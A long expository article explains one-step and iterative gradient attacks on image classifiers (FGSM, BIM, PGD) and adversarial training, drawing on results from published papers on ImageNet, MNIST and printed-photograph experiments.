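# One-step and iterative gradient attacks on image classifiers, with and without adversarial training

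## How one-step and iterative attacks work, and what adversarial training does

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed set, such as the digit on a scanned form or the breed of a dog in a photograph. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their adjustable constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that such a network could classify an image correctly but misclassify a copy that looked the same to a person, if someone chose the tiny differences carefully. An adversarial example is an image changed within a fixed limit to make a classifier err. The choice of changes matters more than their size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that random noise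 causes far fewer errors, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change.

Attacks usually choose how to change an image by following the network's gradient, which indicates for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the answer worse. An attack can compute the gradient once and take one large step, or recompute it before each of many small steps. This choice matters a great deal when testing a defence, because networks trained against weak attacks that need little compute can withstand those attacks and still fail under stronger ones, as Qin, Martens and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019).

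### The loss, the gradient and the budget

Treat an image x as a list of d pixel values. For the 28-by-28 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset d is 784; a colour image has three values at each position. Let y be the true label and θ the weights. From x the network computes a probability for each class, and its answer is the most probable class. The loss measures how badly the network does on this image, and the standard choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

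L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x)

A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

An attack changes the pixels to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack uses ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the d pixel values increases. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, computes all d rates in one backward pass through the network.

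Gradient attacks raise the loss to cause a misclassification, but a higher loss does not guarantee one, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the classifier is right. A loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so another class must have a higher probability. Between these values, whether the image is misclassified depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability.

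The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. If δ is the list of changes, the attacker must keep its maximum norm ‖δ‖∞, the largest absolute value in the list, at or below ε. The permitted images fill a box around x with sides of length 2ε. Any number of pixels may change, and the attacks below typically change nearly all of them. The box is only a convenient stand-in for the set of images that look the same as x to a person. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, list other possible limits, including Euclidean distance and small rotations.

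The size of the change that ε allows depends on the pixel scale. Image files commonly store 256 levels per channel, numbered 0 to 255, and on that scale ε = 8 permits a change of up to eight levels in either direction. Many papers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031. MNIST budgets are far larger, such as 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about 76 levels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defend a budget of 0.25 for MNIST by arguing that each pixel encodes little more than "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits. Some networks also rescale pixels internally. The paper also shows an ImageNet photograph attacked with ε = 0.007, which is one level after that network's conversion but would be 1.8 levels on the 0-to-1 scale.

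### One large step

For a small change δ, a smooth loss is close to its linear approximation. Writing g for the gradient at the unmodified image,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Suppose the attacker trusts this approximation across the whole box and asks which δ makes the right-hand side largest. Each pixel contributes its own term and has its own limit, so the problem splits into d separate ones. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε; if it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. Putting the pixels back together gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

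x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid pixel range. A pixel moves equally far whether its gradient gᵢ is tiny or large. The attack requires computing only one gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest harmful change.

Changes too small to see can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. If a linear score has 784 weights with an average size of 0.05, shifting every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 3.9. Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to explain adversarial examples in general. They argued that networks are built from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and that this makes them vulnerable to linear attacks that need little compute.

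On a linear model, FGSM finds the change within the box that raises the loss most. The same paper reports a logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, trained to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of unmodified digits and 99% of digits attacked with ε = 0.25 (scale 0 to 1). *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) adds that on linear models an iterative attack reduces to FGSM. FGSM also finds the maximum on any other model where no component of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the box, because the loss then keeps rising as each pixel moves in the direction FGSM chose. Extra steps can help only if some of those signs change within the box.

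### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues proposed to repeat FGSM with a small step size α. Their basic iterative method (BIM) runs as follows.

1. Start from the unmodified image: x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image: gₜ = ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y).
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign: z = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ).
4. Clip z, pixel by pixel, to between x − ε and x + ε and to the valid pixel range. The result is xₜ₊₁.
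5. Return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Line 4 clips each pixel relative to the original image x, so no pixel ever changes by more than ε in total, however many steps the attack takes. On the 0-to-255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable. A pixel that has moved to the wrong edge would need 2ε/α steps to reach the opposite edge.

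Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), differs from BIM in its start. It begins at a random point of the box and then applies

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π, the projection, returns the nearest permitted image. For a box, projecting and clipping are the same operation. The formula as Mądry and colleagues print it has x in place of xₜ inside the gradient. Taken literally, that would repeat one and the same sign step, and a run from the unmodified image would end exactly where FGSM ends. It is a slip in the notation, and the 2018 lecture notes carry the index correctly. Recomputing the gradient at each new image is the entire difference between the two kinds of attack.

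The name "projected gradient descent" is also imprecise. The attack increases the loss, and it uses the signs of the gradient, whereas textbook projected gradient methods use the gradient itself. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect for roughly this reason. Mądry and colleagues used signs because that made the step size easier to choose. Some authors also omit the random start. The 2018 notes start PGD at the unmodified image, which makes it identical to BIM.

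Both kinds of attack can also target a particular wrong class. The ImageNet photograph dataset has many classes that differ only slightly, so an attack that only raises the loss may change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore targeted y_LL, the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Their iterative least-likely-class attack repeatedly moves the image towards that class by subtracting the step, which gives xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y_LL)), clipped as before. The one-step version subtracts a single step of size ε.

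### Why smaller steps help

Chan (2020), in *Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, derives the iterative attack by linearising the loss afresh at every step and solving the small linear problem around the current image. How much this gains depends on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the loss has curvature at most β, meaning that the gradient changes by no more than β for each unit of straight-line distance. Taylor's theorem then limits the error of the linear prediction:

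|L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ| ≤ (β/2)(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

One full step moves every pixel by ε, so the squared changes add up to dε² and the prediction can be wrong by at most βdε²/2. If the attack instead takes k steps of size ε/k and computes a new gradient for each, the prediction for each step can be wrong by at most βd(ε/k)²/2. Over k steps, these errors add up to at most βdε²/(2k), so taking ten steps reduces the possible error to a tenth.

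This bounds the worst-case error but doesn't estimate the typical error. It also assumes a smooth loss, while many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones to zero. These networks are piecewise linear, so their slope can change suddenly where the pieces meet. Qin and colleagues trained with a smooth substitute for ReLUs partly for this reason. Even accurate steps are local, so an attack can get stuck at a minor peak of the loss.

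The evidence is mixed on whether real networks are close to linear within the budget, as the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart and found that it crossed many linear pieces, more densely than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That conclusion may be too strong, because a count of pieces does not measure how far the network's output is from the linear prediction, and neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope.

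For each image, Qin and colleagues searched the box for the δ that gave the largest gap between the true loss and its linear prediction, and used that gap as a measure of non-linearity. Their networks classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. The gap was of the order of 10 when training had used attacks of one or two steps, and of the order of 0.1 when it had used four or more. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction useless. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found a linearity error about two orders of magnitude lower in a network trained on three-step PGD than in a normally trained one. The curvature that determines whether an attack needs one step or many therefore depends partly on training.

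### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with two pixels, whose changes are u and v, a budget of 1 for each, and the loss

L(u, v) = 4 + u + 0.5v − 2uv

Its gradient is (1 − 2v, 0.5 − 2u), which is (1, 0.5) at the starting point (0, 0). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 there, but the true loss is 3.5 because the term −2uv subtracts 2. The attack has lowered the loss from its starting value of 4.

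The iterative attack with α = 0.2 begins in the same direction and then turns.

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 4.00 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | 4.22 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 4.28 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.3) | (0.6, 0.2) | 4.46 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.7) | (0.8, 0) | 4.80 |
| 5 | (1, −1.1) | (1, −0.2) | 5.30 |
| 6 | (1.4, −1.5) | (1, −0.4) | 5.60 |
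| 7 | (1.8, −1.5) | (1, −0.6) | 5.90 |
| 8 | (2.2, −1.5) | (1, −0.8) | 6.20 |
| 9 | (2.6, −1.5) | (1, −1) | 6.50 |

After two steps, u is large enough to flip the sign of the gradient for v, so the attack starts decreasing v. From the sixth step on, clipping holds u at 1 while v keeps decreasing. The loss of 6.5 at (1, −1) is the true maximum within the budget. The loss is linear in each pixel when the other is fixed, so its maximum lies at a corner, and the other three corners have losses of 3.5, 5.5 and 0.5.

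In the example, β is 2 and d is 2, so the error bound for one full step is 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, which equals the actual error. The bound for each step of 0.2 is 0.08, so the total error over five steps is at most 0.4.

Step size matters as much as the number of steps. With α = 1, the iterative attack jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both gradient components are negative, so it jumps back to (0, 0) and keeps alternating between the two points. Small steps do not guarantee the best corner either. A run that starts at the random point (−0.5, 0.8) climbs to (−1, 1) and stays there with a loss of 5.5, since every permitted move from that corner lowers the loss. The usual remedy is to run the attack again from another random start. Without the term −2uv, the gradient is (1, 0.5) everywhere, and both attacks end at (1, 1) with the predicted loss of 5.5, but the iterative attack computes five gradients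 to get there and FGSM computes one.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training makes the average loss on unmodified images small and puts no demand on the rest of the box around each image. Adversarial training changes the target. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the aim is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

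where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Their order matters. Because the maximum stands inside, the attacker moves second and fits the perturbation to whatever weights the trainer has chosen, a point that the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* makes at the outset.

For a linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, the inner problem has a closed solution. If the score is w·x + b, the worst perturbation reduces the margin y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and one can train on the reduced margin directly. Deep networks offer no such formula, so training runs an attack instead:

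1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image, using the weights as they now stand.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, on the attacked images.
4. Update the weights and draw the next batch.

Line 3 treats the attacked image as fixed data, which Danskin's theorem justifies when the attack has found the exact maximum. Training must keep repeating line 2, because images that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way with FGSM, weighting the clean and attacked versions of each image equally in the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 (scale 0 to 1), the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They could not test the result with the basic iterative method, which did not yet exist.

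An attack only approximates the inner maximum, so the true worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss it reaches. Finding the worst case exactly is NP-hard, as Qin and colleagues note, which in practice rules it out for large networks, but it is possible for small ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within ε = 0.1 for one MNIST classifier, and found that 4.38% did. Across its experiments, the exact method found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered closely, without outliers. This suggests that better maxima are hard for gradient methods to find, though they may still exist.

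The gap between the attack and the worst case matters more in training than in testing. The training loss can fall because the network has become harder to fool, or because the attack has become worse at fooling it. In the second case, the network may develop gradient masking, where its gradient no longer points to the harmful changes although they still exist. Random starts partly guard against this. According to the tutorial chapter, training without them can flatten the loss exactly at the data points while it stays steep very close by.

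Training on stronger attacks takes more computation. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass through the network for each batch. An attack with k steps adds k more, because every step requires a new gradient. One-step training takes 2 passes per batch, training on a 7-step attack takes 8, and training on a 40-step attack takes 41. Qin and colleagues describe the amount of computation as almost prohibitive for ImageNet, and it is the main reason to train on FGSM instead.

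### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a named budget. An image counts as correctly classified until an attack finds a change that causes an error, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested MNIST networks with a Euclidean budget and found that robust accuracy measured with a heavily repeated PGD attack was about 10% too high on average, and 50.4% too high in the worst case, compared with the lowest value that any attack reached.

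The tutorial chapter trains two identical MNIST networks, one normally and one on 20-step PGD with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01 (scale 0 to 1). The normally trained network has a clean accuracy of 98.9% and a robust accuracy of 29.2% under that attack. The adversarially trained one has 99.2% and 97.2%, though according to the chapter, the gain in clean accuracy is peculiar to MNIST. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy is 97.4% under FGSM and 97.1% under 40-step PGD, so the result hardly depends on which of these attacks is used. The text describes one check as using a smaller step size, but the code sets α = 0.05, five times the usual value. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because the settings are printed.

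A reported robust accuracy can also be higher than any classifier could achieve at the given ε. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that.

The procedures above are white-box attacks because they use the target network's own weights to compute the gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network and tries the resulting image on the target. This often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. In an early MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, the transfer attack did slightly better than the white-box attack, although an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as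 well as one without it. FGSM images computed on the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for images computed on the adversarially trained network itself. The difference is small, but it means that FGSM using the defended network's own gradient missed some harmful changes within the budget.

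## An undefended ImageNet classifier under one step and under many

In the paper that introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a pretrained network with no defence that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They attacked all 50,000 validation images with FGSM, BIM and the iterative least-likely-class attack, using budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 128 on the 0-to-255 scale.

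They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network ranks the true class first, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which it ranks the true class among the first five. Because ImageNet has so many similar classes, the gap between the two roughly indicates how many errors are near misses.

### Step size and number of steps

A step of α = 1 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The rule for the number of steps, min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), gives 5 steps for ε = 4. When ε is above 16, ε + 4 is the smaller term, so the largest budget, 128, gets 132 steps. For ε = 2 the rule gives 2.5, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) rounds down to 2.

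A pixel needs ε steps to reach the edge of the box, and the rule, which Kurakin and colleagues call a heuristic, allows only a few more. Even so, attacking the whole validation set at ε = 16 takes 20 steps per image and a million gradients, compared with 50,000 for FGSM. A step in the wrong direction uses up two steps, because another has to undo it. At ε = 16 a pixel can therefore take two wrong steps and still finish at the edge. At ε = 8 it can take one, and at ε = 4 it can take none.

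Later attacks run far longer, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared six PGD step sizes between ε and ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 150 steps and ten random starts, and found that ε/10 did best on average. A step of 1 is still close to that value at the budgets that matter most here, since it equals ε/8 for a budget of 8 and ε/16 for a budget of 16.

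### Accuracy as the budget grows

At the smallest budgets, FGSM roughly halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Increasing the budget made little further difference until about ε = 32, after which accuracy fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this last decline to the noise, which at such budgets hides the image's content even from people, so the decline is weak evidence about adversarial examples.

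BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM below about ε = 48 but stopped improving beyond that. The iterative least-likely-class attack made the network misclassify most images even at small ε. Both iterative attacks produced finer perturbations than FGSM and didn't always change pixels by the full ε. For the rest of the paper, Kurakin and colleagues kept to ε ≤ 16, where people see slight noise at most.

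The paper shows these results only as curves. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a follow-up about defences, gives numbers for undefended Inception v3 networks trained for comparison. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| BIM | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
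| One-step least-likely-class | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The FGSM row comes from a network with a shorter training run, which probably accounts for its lower clean accuracy.

### Aiming at the least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues' stated reason for introducing the least-likely-class target was to avoid trivial confusions between similar classes, not to strengthen the attack. The target is less necessary on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose ten classes differ plainly from one another. The class that a well-trained network ranks last usually has nothing in common with the true one, so steps towards it lead to errors such as taking a dog for an aeroplane. However, the accuracies above count any wrong answer as an error, whether or not it is the target class.

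The choice of target also greatly affected accuracy. At ε = 16, replacing FGSM with BIM lowered accuracy by 11 points, to 25.9%, and took twenty times the computation. With the least-likely class as the target, going from one step to twenty lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 0.7%, even though BIM could succeed with any wrong class and this attack aimed for a specific one. So for at least 25% of all images, a change within the budget would have caused an error, but BIM did not find it.

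Under BIM at ε = 16, the classifier's top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, only about 3 points above its top-1 accuracy. On nearly every image, the attack either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place.

Untargeted iterative attacks do not generally level off like this. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images that it and six other networks had all classified correctly. At ε = 16, FGSM caused errors on 72.3% of the images and ten-step BIM on all of them. They also varied ε from 1 to 40, with α = 1 and the number of steps proportional to ε. BIM's success rate soon reached 100%, while FGSM became less successful at large ε. They attribute FGSM's decline to its linear approximation, which becomes less accurate further from the original image. Their settings were close to those used in 2016, so neither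 the step size nor the number of steps readily explains why the earlier BIM attack leveled off, and the cause remains unclear.

In recent tests, many steps also did far more damage than one, though the budgets were less carefully reported or matched. *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (Goyal and Chaudhari, 2026) reports that FGSM left Inception v3 with 35.6% accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images and BIM left it with 2.5%, but does not give the budget. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), the accuracy of a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, fell from 80.0% to 46.8% under FGSM and to 5.1% under PGD. The FGSM images were much noisier than the PGD images, so PGD evidently did more harm with smaller changes to the pixels.

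### Printing and photographing the attacked images

In all these attacks, the network receives the exact image file. Kurakin and colleagues also wanted to know whether the changes would survive being printed and photographed. They printed clean and attacked images in pairs on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone. Codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the images. The photographer held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light, without closely controlling angle or distance. If the program missed a corner code, they discarded the photograph, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

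The experiment had two versions for each attack and budget. The average case used 102 randomly chosen images. The prefiltered case used 102 that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its answer. This version represents an attacker who can choose the picture and check the attack on a computer first.

To measure how many attacks the camera undid, they defined the destruction rate:

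d = (images that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation) / (images that it classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked)

The numerator counts only images that are also in the denominator. In the prefiltered case the denominator includes every image, so the destruction rate equals the accuracy on photographs of attacked images. All figures below are top-1 percentages.

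| Attack | ε | Accuracy on attacked files (average case) | Accuracy on their photographs (average case) | Destruction rate (average case) | Destruction rate (prefiltered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| FGSM | 8 | 30.4 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| FGSM | 4 | 33.3 | 52.9 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3 | 54.5 | 61.1 | 49.5 |
| BIM | 16 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
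| BIM | 8 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 52.1 | 64.7 |
| BIM | 4 | 12.7 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 77.5 |
| BIM | 2 | 28.4 | 62.6 | 71.7 | 80.8 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 16 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 87.5 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 8 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 4 | 9.8 | 75.8 | 90.3 | 91.9 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 2 | 20.6 | 68.6 | 82.1 | 93.1 |

At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was by far the most harmful on the image files and FGSM the least. Photographing the images reversed this order, making FGSM the most harmful. About two thirds of the FGSM photographs fooled the network, and about a third of the FGSM photographs did not have the true class among the network's top five predictions. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class attack had almost no effect after photographing, with accuracy at 75.8% on photographs of its images and 76.8% on photographs of the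 clean originals.

The average-case figures are rough. Each row uses a different random set of images, and clean accuracy on the files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3%. The destruction rate for FGSM at ε = 16 is based on about 50 images. BIM's 12.7% at ε = 4 is far below the 28.1% that the follow-up found on the full validation set. FGSM and BIM did about equally well on photographs at ε = 4 and ε = 8. They differ much more clearly in the prefiltered results, where photographing the images at ε = 4 undid 32.4% of the FGSM attacks and 77.5% of the BIM attacks.

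Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to how fine the iterative changes are. Each small step adjusts the pattern to the network's response to exact pixel values, which printing and photographing alter. They had not expected prefiltering to make the iterative attacks more fragile. They suggest that an iterative attack often reaches very high confidence through these delicate adjustments, so selecting for confidence selects the patterns that the camera destroys most easily.

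They checked this by applying simulated transformations to 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changes of brightness and contrast, which leave a fine pattern largely intact, undid less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine patterns, could undo as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, while FGSM attacks again survived most often.

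The explanation fits these results, but the size of the perturbation may matter as well as its fineness. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas the iterative attacks move some pixels by less, so at the same ε the FGSM pattern is stronger overall. The experiment did not compare patterns of equal average strength. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of printed ballots, also complicates the explanation. It evaluated 144,000 printed adversarial examples and found that the attacks whose noise was best preserved in printing were not the more successful ones.

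### Attacks designed for the camera

None of the 2016 attacks modelled the printing and photography, so Kurakin and colleagues describe the success rates as a lower bound on what an attack that did so could achieve. BIM and the least-likely-class attack had high destruction rates, but their perturbations were computed for the digital file, so these results don't show that iterative attacks in general do badly through a camera.

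The experiment also tested only one easy viewing position. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) applied the same destruction-rate measure to prints photographed from other distances and angles, and found that the change of position severely disrupted most attacks. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem by building the variation into the attack. Each step applies random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and brightness, and noise to the image, then follows the average gradient over these versions. For 1,000 ImageNet images, Inception v3 assigned the attacker's chosen class to 96.4% of the transformed versions on average. Those versions were simulated, and the method penalises visible colour changes instead of imposing a fixed ε, so the figure is not comparable with the rates in the table.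 The method also worked on real objects. In 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle from various viewpoints, the network classified it as a rifle 82 times.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) came closest to repeating the 2016 experiment with an attack designed for the camera. At each step they printed the current image, photographed it and computed the gradient from the photograph. They then changed the file according to the signs of that gradient, as if the printer and camera had altered nothing. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, and the attack needs only the direction of the change.

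They tested six images on ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, which recognised five of the six clean images. Ordinary 12-step PGD with ε = 4 fooled it on all six files but on only three of the six photographs. With gradients taken from the camera's photographs, PGD fooled it on all six photographs at ε = 4, whereas FGSM needed ε = 16. Six images are too few for reliable rates, but in this test the change restored the iterative attack's advantage.

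## An ImageNet classifier trained on one-step attacks

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on fairly small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, submitted in November of that year, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They trained the network on one-step attacks, which add little computation, and then tested it against both one-step and iterative attacks.

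### The training procedure

Fifty machines trained the network together, each working on 32 images at a time. For every batch the procedure was as follows.

1. Read 32 training images with their labels.
2. Attack 16 of them with the one-step least-likely-class attack, using the weights as they now stand.
3. Put the attacked images in place of their originals, which leaves 16 clean images and 16 attacked ones.
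4. Compute the loss on this mixed batch, update the weights once and read the next batch.

Let m be the number of images in the batch, k the number of attacked ones and λ the weight of an attacked image relative to a clean one. The loss is

Loss = [ Σ over clean images of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · Σ over attacked images of L(θ, xᵢ_adv, yᵢ) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the denominator is 20.8, so the clean half of the batch gets 77% of the weight and the attacked half gets 23%. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two equally.

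Mixing clean and attacked images in one batch mattered because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values by their average and spread across the batch. If a batch held only attacked images, those statistics would come from attacked images alone.

Kurakin and colleagues also drew a new budget ε for every image, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. They took the absolute value of a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8, cut off at 16 (on a scale of 0 to 255). This favours small budgets, with about half of the draws below 5 and fewer than a third above 8.

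Training ran for about 150,000 iterations, or 240 million images across the 50 machines. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives this as 187 passes through the training set. The first 10,000 iterations used only clean images, so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training further hardly changed accuracy on clean images, but lowered accuracy by up to 4 points under attacks with large budgets.

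Attacking a few images per training batch was enough for most of the gain. With 4 of the 32 images attacked, accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.7% to 65.8%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 78%. With 16 attacked, accuracy was 75.4% under attack and 77.6% on clean images. Attacking all 32 added less than half a percentage point under attack and lowered clean accuracy to 76.3%, so Kurakin and colleagues chose to attack half of each batch.

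### Which one-step attack to train on

They chose the least-likely-class attack after comparing several alternatives. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent after 90,000 iterations, with FGSM as the test attack in every row.

| Attack used in training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| FGSM | 74.9 | 79.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| FGSM with the predicted label in place of the true one | 76.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
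| One step towards a less certain answer | 76.4 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 72.2 |
| Random choice of +ε or −ε for each pixel | 76.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 32.7 |

Random noise gave no protection, although it moved every pixel as far as FGSM does. The FGSM row looks best, but its accuracies are higher under attack than on clean images, an artefact that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. Excluding that row, the two attacks that push images towards a chosen class gave the most protection.

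The paper claims that training on any one-step attack increases robustness to all the one-step attacks tested. The row for the predicted label supports this only weakly, with a gain of 3 points at ε = 8. The result is also odd, because whenever the network classifies an image correctly, its predicted label is the true label, and both versions of FGSM produce exactly the same attacked image. A network that had learned to withstand its own training attack should therefore have withstood FGSM on most of the 76.4% of clean images it classified correctly. Its accuracy under FGSM was only 40.9%, so it evidently hadn't learned to withstand even its training attack, and Kurakin and colleagues don't explain why.

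*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disputes their choice. It reports that FGSM did more damage than the least-likely-class and random-class attacks, both to a normally trained network and to networks trained on any of the three attacks, and therefore recommends training on FGSM. In the ImageNet results, however, the one-step least-likely-class attack did more damage than FGSM to undefended Inception v3 networks. Which attack is stronger may well depend on the dataset and the number of classes.

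### Accuracy under one step and under many

The main results compare the network trained on one-step least-likely-class attacks with a normally trained one. The figures are top-1 accuracies in percent on the 50,000 validation images.

| Test attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | Normal | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
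| One-step least-likely-class | Adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | Normal | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
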